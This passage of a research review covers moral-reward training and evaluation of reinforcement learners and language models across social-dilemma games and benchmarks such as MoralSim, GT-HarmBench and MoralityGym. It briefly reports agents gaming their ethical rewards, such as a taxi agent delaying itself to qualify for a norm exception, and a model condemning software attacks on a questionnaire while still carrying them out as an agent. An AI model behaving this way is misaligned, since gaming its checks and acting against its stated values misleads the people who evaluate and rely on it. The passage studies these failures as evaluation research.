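Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, applied moral rewards like those of their earlier studies to Gemma2-2b-it, a small open model from Google. Companies usually fine-tune language models on people's ratings, which leave the underlying moral values implicit. A reward formula states them openly. Training worked like this:

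1. A prompt described a repeated prisoner's dilemma, including the payoffs and the previous moves.
2. The model replied with the label of one of the two moves.
3. A program calculated the reward from both players' moves.
4. PPO adjusted the model's weights to make well-rewarded replies more likely.

As before, the deontological reward penalised defecting against an opponent that had just cooperated, this time by 3 points, and the utilitarian reward was the total payoff. The team also trained models on the game payoff alone and on the game payoff plus the deontological penalty. The table compares these last two rewards, using the payoffs from the background section and assuming the opponent repeats its last move.

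| Reward | Cooperate with a cooperator | Defect against a cooperator | Cooperate with a defector | Defect against a defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game payoff | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Game payoff plus deontological penalty | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Of the four rewards, only the combined one favours cooperating with cooperators and defecting against defectors, as tit-for-tat does.

The opponents were tit-for-tat, another language model, and programs that always cooperated, always defected or moved at random. The choice of opponent affects what the model can learn from a reward. The deontological penalty never applies against a program that always defects, so every reply earns 0 and the model learns nothing about the norm. If the program always cooperates, the model can learn not to exploit others, but it cannot learn how to treat a defector.

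In another test, the team trained the model on game payoffs until it developed a selfish strategy, then switched to a moral reward at episode 500. The model unlearned the selfish strategy. This is encouraging because the gathering-game experiments did not establish whether agents that had already learned to behave badly would change. But a game with two moves is a much easier test than one in which five agents compete for apples.

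### Learning a principle or a label

Tennant and colleagues then tested the fine-tuned models on four other two-player, two-move games: the stag hunt, Chicken, Bach or Stravinsky, and Defective Coordination. Some of the moral strategies carried over to several of these games, but the failures are better evidence of what the models had learned.

In Defective Coordination, both players do best if both choose the move called "defect". Suppose each player gets 4 if both defect, 1 if both cooperate, and nothing if their moves differ. The total is then 8 if both defect and at most 2 if either cooperates. A model that had learned to maximise the total would defect, at least against a partner likely to do the same. The utilitarian model still cooperated. It had apparently learned that cooperating is good, which was true in the prisoner's dilemma, rather than learning to maximise the total.

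This game does not test the deontological model. The model's norm forbids defecting against a cooperator, whatever the payoffs are. A model that always cooperates never breaks this norm, so it can get a perfect score in every game without using the payoffs.

Other tests changed details that have no moral significance. When the team swapped the meanings of the move labels, or the order in which the payoff matrix listed the moves, the results reversed. The models had evidently learned, at least in part, to pick a particular label or position. When the prompt gave no payoffs, their choices were close to random. Selfish training also affected the model's choices outside the training game, so a habit that carries over doesn't show that the model has understood anything ethical.

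*MoralReason* (2025) similarly objects that the training and test games are so alike that it is difficult to prove the model generalised. It also criticises rewarding only the final choice, because this ignores the model's reasoning. The similarity between the games matters less for the negative results, because if swapping two labels is enough to reverse a model's behaviour in a familiar game, there is little reason to trust it in an unfamiliar one.

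### From number games to unrelated environments

*Pedagogical Games*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reports transfer between much less similar settings. The training again used explicit moral rewards, in purely numerical games with no moral language. The fine-tuned model took up to 35% fewer harmful actions in unrelated interactive environments. Shared action names can't easily explain this, because the games and the test environments had little text in common.

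The improvement occurred only when the model trained on repeated public goods games. In a public goods game, each of $N$ players starts with $E$ tokens and contributes $c_i$ of them to a pool. The game multiplies the pool by $a$, a number between 1 and $N$, and divides it equally, so player $i$ ends with

$$E - c_i + \frac{a}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} c_j.$$

With four players and $a = 2$, each token contributed returns half a token to each player. The contributor loses half a token, and the other three gain a total of 1.5 tokens.

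Training on pairwise games of reciprocity, such as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, did not produce the improvement. This may be because a model can do well in a pairwise game by learning a rule for responding to its partner's last move, which has no obvious use outside the game. In a public goods game, a player can't withhold its contribution from one free-rider without also hurting everyone else, so the model may have to learn something closer to concern for a group. This is only a guess, but it would fit the limited transfer in Tennant and colleagues' experiments, which also used a pairwise training game.

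The difficulty of the training environment also had to match the model's ability, so a set of games that worked for one model may not work for a larger or smaller one. The 35% reduction is the largest, not a typical one. A model can also reduce its harmful actions by doing less of everything, so a reduction is stronger evidence of ethical behaviour when the model still does its task well.

Fine-tuning on examples, without reinforcement learning, can also instil ethical behaviour. *LLMs as Machini Moralis* describes fine-tuning GPT-4o on examples of choices in economic games. A program generates the examples by working out the best action for an agent with specified preferences, so no one has to rate the model's answers. In *Alignment Propagation*, Zheng, Hsing and colleagues had a stronger model produce examples of cooperative play in the Red-Black Game, a social dilemma in which agents discuss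 their choices as a group. They fine-tuned one "seed" agent on these examples and placed it among agents with no such training.

With one seed, the group's cooperation rate in new Red-Black scenarios rose from 26% to 62%. With five seeds, it reached 96%. The team then moved the seeds, with no further training, to Sugarscape, a simulated world where agents negotiate over resources in pairs. There, 91.5% of trades succeeded, compared with 21.6% for agents without the training. Seeds had less influence in pairs, where about half the agents had to be seeds to shift the group, compared with a fifth when everyone heard the discussion. The trading result is good evidence that cooperative behaviour can carry over to a new environment, but a successful trade isn't necessarily fair, since an agent that accepts any offer would also complete many trades.

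### Lessons that made agents less cooperative

Games can teach the wrong lesson too. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, took four different language models through a curriculum of increasingly complex games. The full curriculum started with a two-player prisoner's dilemma, moved on to a four-player version and a short public goods game, and ended with a ten-round public goods game in which players could pay to punish one another. These are the average payoffs in the final game, from about 30 trials of each kind:

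| Preparation | Average payoff in tokens | Change from no preparation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 211.7 | – |
| Short public goods game only | 199.0 | −6.0% |
| All the games in random order | 182.0 | −14.0% |
| Full curriculum in the planned order | 153.6 | −27.4% |

The loss from the short public goods game could be due to chance, given how much the payoffs varied between trials, but the loss from the full curriculum is far too large to be. The order of the games also mattered, since the same games in random order did about half as much harm.

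The curriculum changed only the agents' prompts, leaving their weights the same. After each game, a separate model, Claude Opus 4.1, read the records of the games so far and wrote a strategic lesson, which the program placed at the start of the next prompt. The agents had no moral reward. The result therefore doesn't contradict *Pedagogical Games*, which changed the weights and used moral rewards.

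In the early games, which lasted only three rounds, defecting was the rational choice. One agent cited the lessons from these games when it decided that "preemptive defection from Round 1 is the dominant strategy" in the final game, although that game's ten rounds and threat of punishment had changed the incentives. Madmoun and Lahlou call this learned pessimism. They acknowledge that a curriculum starting with games where cooperation works might have had the opposite effect, but they did not test this.

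Letting each agent send the others a single word before choosing was a much simpler intervention, and it worked better in another game, a four-player stag hunt. In groups of four different models, the cooperation rate rose from zero to 48.3%. In groups made up of two pairs of related models, the rate barely changed, from 52.2% to 50.0%, but the average payoff rose from 17.9 to 30.0 because the agents stopped miscoordinating.

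Madmoun and Lahlou tested messages and a curriculum in different games, so these results don't show that messages are better. In a stag hunt, an agent does best by cooperating if it expects the others to, so a promise to cooperate is believable. In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, an agent gains by making the same promise and breaking it.

### When doing the right thing costs payoff

To tell what special training added, a designer also needs to know how the model behaves without it. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) introduces a set of tests for this purpose, called MoralSim. The tests present a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a repeated public goods game as three business stories each, in which defecting means misreporting earnings to a partner, violating users' privacy or polluting.

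In the privacy story, two rival companies decide each month which data to train their models on. There are 100 new customers a month, and each company gets 50 if both respect privacy. If only one violates it, that company gets 75 and its rival gets 25. If both violate it, a scandal leaves them with 30 each. The prompts did not tell the agents what goal to pursue.

Each of nine models played against a program that always cooperated and one that always defected. These are the results for five of them:

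| Model | Cooperation without a moral story | Cooperation with one | Matched the opponent's last move (with a story) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.8% | 76.3% | 52.7% |
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet | 34.0% | 55.8% | 76.1% |
| o3-mini | 20.1% | 46.9% | 55.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.7% | 15.3% | 60.7% |
| Qwen-3-235B | 0.0% | 7.9% | 55.6% |

Across all nine models, a moral story raised average cooperation from about 17% to 41%. Every model cooperated more, but none did so consistently. They cooperated less in the prisoner's dilemma than in the public goods game, and less when a low payoff could end the simulation early.

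Backmann and colleagues count every act of cooperation as moral, even towards an opponent that always defects. A tit-for-tat player would score only slightly above 50%, since it would soon stop cooperating with that opponent. Claude-3.7-Sonnet's score of 55.8% may therefore partly reflect retaliation. It matched its opponent's last move more often than any other model did, and the opponent's behaviour was the best predictor of its choices.

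Whether retaliation is an acceptable excuse depends on the story. A company that misreports its earnings to a dishonest partner harms only that partner, but a company that pollutes because its rival pollutes harms people outside the dispute. Most models did worst in the privacy story, where users bear the harm, and best in the earnings story. Backmann and colleagues suggest that the models cooperate more readily with partners than with competitors. If so, the relationship between the players influenced the models more than the harm to outsiders did.

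### The same game in different words

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers far more situations. A language model turned entries from a catalogue of AI risks into 1,535 scenarios, each with the structure of one of six standard games. In one, a prisoner's dilemma, two defence ministers decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment. The same model played both sides of each scenario, once and without communication. The figures below are the shares of choices that maximised the two players' total payoff.

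| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag hunt | All six games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% | 92% | 70% | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 87% | 84% | 81% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 91% | 31% | 63% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 91% | 85% | 63% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 54% | 20% | 35% |
| Average of 15 models | 47% | 77% | 57% | 61% |

The overall average of 61% combines different kinds of failure. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash have the same overall score, but GPT-5.2 did much better in the prisoner's dilemma and Gemini 3 Flash in the stag hunt. In the stag hunt, the best outcome for the group is also the best for each player, so failure there reflects caution rather than selfishness. The average was 47% in the prisoner's dilemma, where ethics conflicts most clearly with payoff. More capable models did not reliably do better, and the older GPT-4o, for example, scored 76% overall.

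Cobben and colleagues also varied how they presented the same games. When they added numerical payoffs to the stories, the share of socially best choices in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken fell by 10.6 percentage points on average. When they removed the stories and left only the payoffs, models chose the equilibrium move, defection, in about 91% of prisoner's dilemmas. In games where both players had to pick the same option, listing the options in a random order lowered the success rate by 10.5 percentage points from 85%, because some models had been coordinating by picking the first option listed.

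Some of these sensitivities are justified. A story about autonomous weapons involves people who might be killed, and a table of points does not, so a model can reasonably defect for points but refuse to defect when lives are at stake. But the order of two options has no moral significance. A model that has learned an ethical principle should respond to changes in who gets hurt and ignore changes in labels and order. By this standard, Tennant and colleagues' utilitarian model failed both ways, since it ignored a change in payoffs that should have changed its choice and responded to a change in labels.

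Exact wording may matter less than these results suggest. When Backmann and colleagues paraphrased their prompts but kept the stories the same, cooperation changed by only 1.8 points on average. This evidence is limited to two models in two situations, but it suggests that those models were responding to the content of the stories rather than to particular phrases.

Because framing affects how often models cooperate, a test of transfer should compare the fine-tuned model with the same model before fine-tuning, on the same stories. Suppose a designer fine-tunes a model on bare numerical games and finds that it cooperates in 50% of prisoner's dilemmas with a story. Models cooperate about 9% of the time with bare payoffs, but the average model in GT-HarmBench cooperated in 47% of the stories without any such training. Most of the difference between 9% and 50% could therefore come from the stories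 rather than the fine-tuning.

Changing the situation can help more than changing its description. In tests on six models, Cobben and colleagues added a trusted mediator that privately recommended a move to each player, which raised the share of socially best outcomes by 31 points from a baseline of 62%. Messages and contracts also helped on average, but not in Chicken, where the worst outcome is a crash that occurs if neither player gives way. Models that expected the other side to give way often went straight ahead, and crashes rose from 6% to 26% with messages and 38% with contracts. The success of one-word messages in the stag hunt doesn't carry over to every game.

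### Longer histories

An agent can also face an unfamiliar situation within the same game, because the record of past rounds keeps growing. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play four social dilemmas for up to 500 rounds and varied how many past rounds the models were shown. A longer history reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1% of the time when shown two past rounds and 20.6% when shown 80.

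When Liu and colleagues kept the prompt the same length but replaced the real history with invented cooperative rounds, much of the cooperation returned, so prompt length alone doesn't explain the decline. A long record keeps a defection and the retaliation that follows in the prompt for many rounds, which seems to make agents less likely to cooperate again. A model that does well in a single round, as in GT-HarmBench, may therefore behave quite differently after 80 rounds.

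The team also tried to correct this weakness through training. They collected examples of reasoning from a public goods game, kept those about long-term results, and used supervised learning, with no reward, to fine-tune Mistral-7B on them. With 80 rounds of history, cooperation rose by 14.7 to 79.3 points in all four games, although the training examples came from only one of them.

The games used different labels for the cooperative move, so the model can't have learned merely to repeat a label. This is better evidence of transfer than the results with Gemma, which reversed when the labels changed meaning. But the team selected the examples for their reasoning, and 98% of them also ended in cooperation. The model may have learned to look ahead, or to find and choose the cooperative option. Either habit would raise its score in all four games, because all four games count cooperation as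 success. Testing the model on Defective Coordination would distinguish the two habits, since a model that looks ahead should choose the move called "defect" in that game.

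## Checking whether the learned behaviour is ethical

A high ethical reward is weak evidence that an agent behaves ethically, because the score comes from the same reward function that the agent was trained to maximise. If the designer left a consideration out of that function, the score leaves it out too. Tennant and colleagues' deontological agents earned high moral rewards while choosing partners that exploited them, and Alcaraz's taxi broke no norms because it made itself late enough to qualify for an exception. The researchers noticed these problems only because they examined more than the ethical reward.

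### Measures outside the reward

One remedy is to measure outcomes that matter morally but don't appear in the reward. In the gathering game, for example, agents received the ethical reward for donating, and Mayoral-Macau and colleagues also counted how often all the agents survived. Other teams measured inequality or the well-being of the worst-off agent. A single measure can still be incomplete. The survival rates didn't reflect the longer time that the weakest agent probably spent in need.

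An outside measure also stops being independent once designers tune the reward to improve results on it. If they raise the ethical weight until every agent survives, survival has become part of the training target, and they need a different measure to test the learned behaviour.

Comparing an agent with one trained by another ethical method is more informative than comparing it with one that has no ethics, but few teams use the same test environment. Vishwanath and colleagues describe systematic evaluation as an open problem. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) is an exception, comparing four ethical methods on the same network and game.

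### Averages that hide bad episodes

Singh and colleagues argue that an average is the wrong measure for harms such as killing a harmless creature, since good conduct in one episode does nothing for a creature that died in another. Suppose one agent kills one creature in every second episode, and another kills ten in one episode out of twenty. Both average half a killing per episode, but in the worst tenth of episodes the first averages one killing and the second averages five.

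Their agents played Craftax, a survival game in which a player gathers food and materials and makes tools. In the "No Killing" test, cows, bats and snails are easy food, but the agent can farm instead. The four methods were:

- a fixed penalty for each violation, which in some versions also ended the episode;
- a weighted sum, tried with several ethical weights;
- a Lagrangian method, which raises the penalty during training while the average number of violations exceeds a budget and lowers it otherwise;
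- a per-episode budget, which gives the agent almost no credit for its task return in any episode where it exceeds the budget.

With a budget of $k$ violations, an agent that commits $v$ violations and earns a task return of $R$ receives

$$u = \frac{R}{1 + e^{-12(k + 0.5 - v)}} - v.$$

For $k = 1$ and $R = 34$, one killing leaves the agent with about 32.9, and a second reduces this to −1.9. The formula applies to each episode's totals before any averaging, so good behaviour in one episode can't make up for killings in another.

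Judged by average return and average violations, the four methods were indistinguishable. The differences appeared in the distribution of violations across about 2,400 episodes per method:

| Method | Average task return | Episodes with more than one killing | Average killings in the worst tenth of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-episode budget of 1 | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Lagrangian, average budget of 0.5 | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
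| Weighted sum, ethical weight of 0.1 | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The comparison is probably unfair to the weighted sum, although Singh and colleagues call it generous because the weighted sum had a higher return. An agent that accepts more killing in exchange for more return will have worse episodes under any method, and the weighted-sum agent's killing rate was nearly twice that of the agent with the per-episode budget. The Lagrangian agent is a better match for the agent with the per-episode budget, and the gap between those two is only a tenth of a killing. The gap was much larger in a second test, which limited how much wood an agent could cut. The agent with the per-episode budget exceeded the limit by more than one unit in 10% of episodes, compared with 55% for the Lagrangian agent, although one of the training runs in that test collapsed.

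The result also has some of the circularity it was meant to avoid, because the winning method was trained on a per-episode limit and then scored on how well it kept to one. The winning agent still killed a creature in roughly half its episodes, because its limit allowed one kill per episode. A stricter version almost never killed anything, but its average return was 30.9, against 37.1 for an agent with no ethical training.

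The results also depend on how testers count violations. Craftax records only the first killing of each type of creature in an episode, so an agent that killed one cow would look the same as an agent that killed ten. Singh and colleagues counted every death instead.

### New partners, new incentives and human judges

An agent may behave well only with the partners or payoffs it met in training, so testers can change them to check whether it still behaves well. Backmann and colleagues tested language models this way in their pollution story, replacing the programmed opponents with other language models. GPT-4o and Claude-3.7-Sonnet kept high morality scores in the public goods game. In the prisoner's dilemma, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.3-70B rarely cooperated with any type of opponent.

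Some changes in behaviour are acceptable. Tit-for-tat cooperates with cooperators and retaliates against defectors, and many people would approve. Testers therefore need to decide before the test which changes in an agent's situation should affect its behaviour. An agent might have good reason to stop cooperating with a new partner that has a record of cheating, but it shouldn't pollute just because the bonus for polluting is larger.

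People could also watch trained agents and judge whether their behaviour is ethical, but researchers have rarely tried this. The harvest, gathering and smart-grid experiments all scored their agents by formula, even though the purpose was to produce behaviour that people would find acceptable.

*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) is a rare study in which people judged agents' conduct. Its 21 participants, recruited from the University of Waterloo, assessed whether an agent behaved "respectfully" on a 6 × 6 grid with apples, garbage and three other agents. More than half were unfamiliar with reinforcement learning, but judging respectful behaviour does not require that knowledge. However, the group was small and young, with an average age of about 24, and the study aimed to learn rewards from people's judgements rather than to audit a finished agent.

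An audit would need far fewer answers from people than training does. If people prefer the ethically trained agent's behaviour 60% of the time, about 200 independent comparisons would usually be enough to detect that preference. The judges shouldn't know which agent had the ethical training, and some should be people the agent's decisions would affect.

### MoralityGym

*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) offers a shared set of tests to replace the one-off environments that most teams build. It contains 98 scenarios based on the trolley problem. In each, a robot has to reach a goal on a grid while trolleys threaten people, animals or other robots. The robot can push bystanders or pull levers to redirect a trolley. The moral score is separate from the task reward, which is 100 for reaching the goal, −1 per step and −100 if a trolley hits the robot.

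Testers first choose a ranked list of norms, which Rosen and colleagues call a *morality chain*. Each norm $i$ gets a score $M_i$ between 0 and 1, where 1 means perfect compliance, estimated by default from 100 episodes. The overall score is a weighted average:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i M_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_k = 1, \qquad w_{i-1} = \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(1 + \sum_{j=i}^{k} w_j\Big)$$

The lowest-ranked norm, number $k$, has a weight of 1. The constant $\beta$ is the smallest difference in compliance that counts as significant. If $\beta = 0.01$, the second-lowest norm has a weight of 200, and a third norm ranked above them would have a weight of 20,200. A difference of 0.01 in compliance with a higher norm therefore always outweighs any differences on the norms below it.

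In one scenario, a trolley will kill five people unless the robot diverts it towards three others or pushes one bystander into its path. The formula gives these scores for two norms, "minimise harm" and "don't harm anyone personally":

| Policy | Deaths | Score if avoiding personal harm ranks first | Score if minimising harm ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Divert the trolley | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
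| Push the bystander | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

The order of the policies is right under both rankings, but the size of the scores is misleading. If avoiding personal harm ranks first, a robot that lets five people die scores 0.995, and saving two lives adds only 0.002. Readers need to see the score for each norm as well as the total.

Rosen and colleagues tested five learners. One moved at random, and one used PPO with the task reward alone. The other three also received a moral cost calculated from the norm weights. "Shaped" PPO subtracts this cost from the reward. PPO-Lagrangian and constrained policy optimisation (CPO) are designed to keep the cost below a threshold. The table averages the five learners' published scores over the scenarios listed for each ranking.

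| Ranking | Random | PPO | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO | Shaped PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise harm to humans, then animals, then robots | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| The same, plus a norm of self-preservation | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Avoid personal harm before minimising total harm | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| The same, plus a norm of self-preservation | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.76 | 0.98 |

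The random agent beat ordinary PPO in 12 of the 14 combinations of ranking and scenario. It probably scored well on personal harm because it was rarely in a position to push anyone. A good moral score can come from incompetence, so testers have to read it alongside the task return, which MoralityGym also records.

Shaped PPO won every comparison, but the moral cost it was trained to minimise and its final score came from the same ranked norms and weights. Its success shows that PPO can learn to minimise such a cost in these grids, but it is no evidence that the ranking or the weights are right. PPO-Lagrangian's poor results are more informative, because it was trained with the same cost and still did worse than the random agent in 13 of the 14 combinations. Rosen and colleagues conclude that existing safety methods often fail on such problems. Some of PPO-Lagrangian's failure may be due to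 tuning, since nothing in the method pushes the cost lower once it is below the chosen threshold.

When a norm prohibits an action, such as pushing people, only the first violation in each episode adds to the cost. A second push adds nothing unless it also increases the total harm. Counting violations, as Singh and colleagues do, would fix this. Rosen and colleagues themselves point out that a strict ranking can't represent tragic dilemmas, in which two conflicting norms are equally strong.

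### What an evaluation should cover

MoralityGym measures compliance with a ranking that someone has to supply. Timon Deschamps's doctoral thesis addresses the prior question of what makes an agent ethically aligned, and uses a smart-grid simulator to illustrate why alignment is hard to evaluate. Deschamps concludes that learning with several objectives is a suitable foundation for ethical agents but needs further properties.

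In an earlier review, Deschamps and colleagues proposed four such properties: an ethical agent should put its user's experience first, adapt as society changes, follow norms and take account of other agents. These can conflict, as when a user wants something the norms forbid. An evaluator who gives such an agent one overall score has already decided which property matters more. Deschamps and colleagues also warn that success may be more complicated than a sum of rewards.

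The thesis identifies two further difficulties. First, the user and the agent may have different information, so an agent can pursue its stated objective faithfully and still make trade-offs the user would reject. For instance, a household that sees only its own energy bill might approve of a building that leaves its neighbours short of energy. Second, users may care about each individual outcome, so that a good result doesn't make up for a bad one. Singh and colleagues' per-episode measures are meant for this case. Deschamps develops more compact methods for learning in this setting when there are many objectives.

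### Whether maximising a reward can be moral

Even perfect test results would not settle the philosophical question of what could justify calling a reinforcement learner's behaviour moral. Aleks Knoks and Marija Slavkovik take up this question in *Metanormative Theory for RL Based Moral Agents* (2026). They draw on metanormative theory, the branch of philosophy that studies concepts such as "good", "wrong" and "reason" across morality, self-interest and other domains.

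Because rewards come in degrees but right and wrong do not, Knoks and Slavkovik count an action as morally right if it belongs to the policy that maximises moral reward, even if the action itself earns a penalty. The number of penalties an agent receives can therefore differ from the number of wrong actions it takes. For example, a robot that has to jostle someone to reach an injured person might lose a point for jostling and still be doing the right thing.

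This account requires a moral reward function separate from the task reward. The behaviour that best serves the agent's own goals may be morally wrong, and nobody can tell the two standards apart once they are combined into one number.

Acting well may also depend on why an agent acts. Suppose someone donates to Doctors Without Borders because most of its doctors have brown eyes. Donating is right because people are dying, but that isn't why this person donates. Philosophers call a response *fitting* when it is made for the reasons that make it right.

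Rewards represent reasons poorly in two ways. There are usually several reasons for and against an action, but an ordinary learner receives one number. Reasons also differ in kind, but a broken promise and an injury might both reduce an agent's reward by 5 points, and the learner then cannot tell which of them it is avoiding. The only available justification for the agent's action is that it maximised the reward.

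Knoks and Slavkovik use this framework to assess three existing proposals.

Abel, MacGlashan and Littman's "cake or death" example includes a "true" ethical reward that gives moral words a clear meaning, a strength that later work often lacks. The agent learns to ask which action is ethical and then to do it. Knoks and Slavkovik object that it learns only one of the morally optimal policies, and that the policy is moral by accident, because the agent chose it to maximise expected reward. This seems too harsh, since the only reward in the example is the ethical one, and a conscientious person who was unsure would also ask first.

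Noothigattu and co-authors trained one Pac-Man policy on the game's points and another on a reward inferred from demonstrations in which Pac-Man did not eat the ghosts. A third program switched between the two policies. The inferred reward penalised eating ghosts but also reflected ordinary play, such as eating dots. Knoks and Slavkovik conclude that this setup has no moral reward, and so no principled basis for calling any of the behaviour moral.

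Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, who rank moral values and give each its own reward, come closest to the ideal because separate rewards allow for different kinds of moral reason. But their ranking is the same in every situation. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner, yet in other circumstances a promise might matter more than someone's welfare. Knoks and Slavkovik also doubt that "achievement", the agent's success at its own task, is a moral value. When achievement ranks above a real moral value, the agent learns to put its task ahead of that value.

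The criticism of the fixed ranking is the most useful to designers, and Chaput's dilemma method partly addresses it by letting users settle the same conflict differently in different contexts. The verdict on Pac-Man is less persuasive, because an observer can count the ghosts that Pac-Man eats and judge the result by a moral standard that was never part of the training, much as MoralityGym does. The lack of a moral reward limits what we can say about the agent's own standard, but we can still judge its conduct.

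### Building reasons into the learner

If the problem is that a reward doesn't show the reasons behind it, a designer could represent those reasons separately. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, a master's thesis by Lisa Dargasz, describes a working prototype in which a robot has to deliver a parcel across a narrow bridge. There may be people on the bridge, whom the robot could knock into the water, and people who have already fallen in and will drown without help.

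The robot works from a set of rules that link facts to duties:

- If someone is in the water, the robot ought to rescue them.
- If someone is on the bridge, the robot ought not to push them off.

If the robot can't fulfil both duties, a priority order determines which duty it fulfils. The robot must still learn how to deliver parcels and carry out a rescue through reinforcement learning. A filter can enforce the prohibition on pushing by blocking the forbidden moves.

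The robot learns its rules from a *moral judge*, such as a group of people with a stake in what it does. If the robot ignores a drowning person because it has no rule about people in the water, the judge tells it that it had a reason to attempt a rescue, and the robot adds a rule to do so. It can learn which rules take priority from corrections in the same way. In the first experiments, a program served as the judge, and the robot learned the intended reasons and acted on them.

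This design addresses much of Knoks and Slavkovik's objection. The robot goes to the rescue because a person is in the water, in the sense that deleting the rule would remove the duty. It can also apply the rule on a different bridge, whereas it would have to relearn a table of returns.

However, the robot's reasons are only as good as the judge's corrections. Dargasz describes a robot that learns to push someone off the bridge if that is the only way to reach a drowning person, and regards this as arguably sound reasoning. A different judge could teach the opposite priority, and the robot would follow it just as consistently. The rules also leave out probabilities, a weakness the thesis discusses. A rule that puts rescue first would apply equally whether the rescue was almost certain to succeed or almost hopeless.

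### Stable dispositions

Ghasemi and Crowley judge an agent's ethics by its habits. In virtue ethics, an honest person stays honest even when lying would benefit them. They propose treating virtues as features of a policy that persist when partners, incentives or surroundings change, and testing for them by swapping an agent's partners and reversing its incentives. Agents could acquire such habits by observing others that behave reasonably well, even if none of them is a perfect example.

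One existing technique, *affinity-based* reinforcement learning, pulls a policy towards a template of virtuous behaviour. The agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda L,$$

where $L$ is the average squared difference between the agent's action probabilities and the template's, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the pull. In a small role-playing environment inspired by the video game *Papers, Please*, a larger $\lambda$ moved the agent's rate of honest actions closer to the template's.

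A simple case shows how stable a habit this produces. Suppose the template is honest 90% of the time and dishonesty earns $g$ more than honesty. The agent then does best to be honest with probability $0.9 - g/(2\lambda)$, or never if that is negative. At $\lambda = 5$, it is honest 80% of the time when $g = 1$, 60% when $g = 3$, and never when $g = 9$. A large enough gain therefore makes the agent dishonest, just as it would under an ordinary penalty. If the agent stops learning after training, its habits will survive a change of incentives, but only because it no longer responds to any incentive.

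Ghasemi and Crowley offer a research plan and report no experiments. They suggest combining a filter for absolute prohibitions with a program that chooses between a virtue-based policy and a utilitarian one. They leave open whether reinforcement learning must eventually reduce all ethical guidance to a single number. Behaviour can also be stable without being ethical. Tennant and colleagues' aggressive agents, which earn a reward whenever they defect, would easily pass a partner-swap test.

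### Whether acceptable conduct is enough

Many designers would not require an agent to act for the right reasons or have good character. Deschamps and colleagues count behaviour as ethically aligned if its outcomes are acceptable under an ethical framework that people have chosen. Knoks and Slavkovik partly agree. They grant that even very simple machines can help or harm people, and that we can assess those effects without deciding whether the machine deserves praise or blame. For example, if a delivery robot swerves to avoid a pedestrian, the pedestrian is equally safe whatever made it swerve.

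The practical weakness of this view is that testers can observe an agent in only a small share of the situations it will meet. What it does in the rest depends on which features of a situation it has learned to respond to. For example, a robot that swerves around people because it detects their bright jackets may not swerve for a child, whereas one that detects the people themselves probably will.

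Testers can check which facts a robot responds to by changing one fact at a time, without settling any philosophical questions. If removing the person changes the robot's path and changing the jacket doesn't, the robot is responding to the right fact, at least in the cases tested. Experiments that swapped the move labels for Tennant and colleagues' language models used this method and showed that the models had partly learned the labels.

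A language model's answers to questions about its reasons may not match its behaviour. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues against relying on such answers, and cites psychological research on the same gap in people, including comparisons of hypothetical and real moral choices and studies of how ethics professors behave. For example, a model could answer on a questionnaire that attacking a software project is harmful, and still carry out such an attack when working as an agent.
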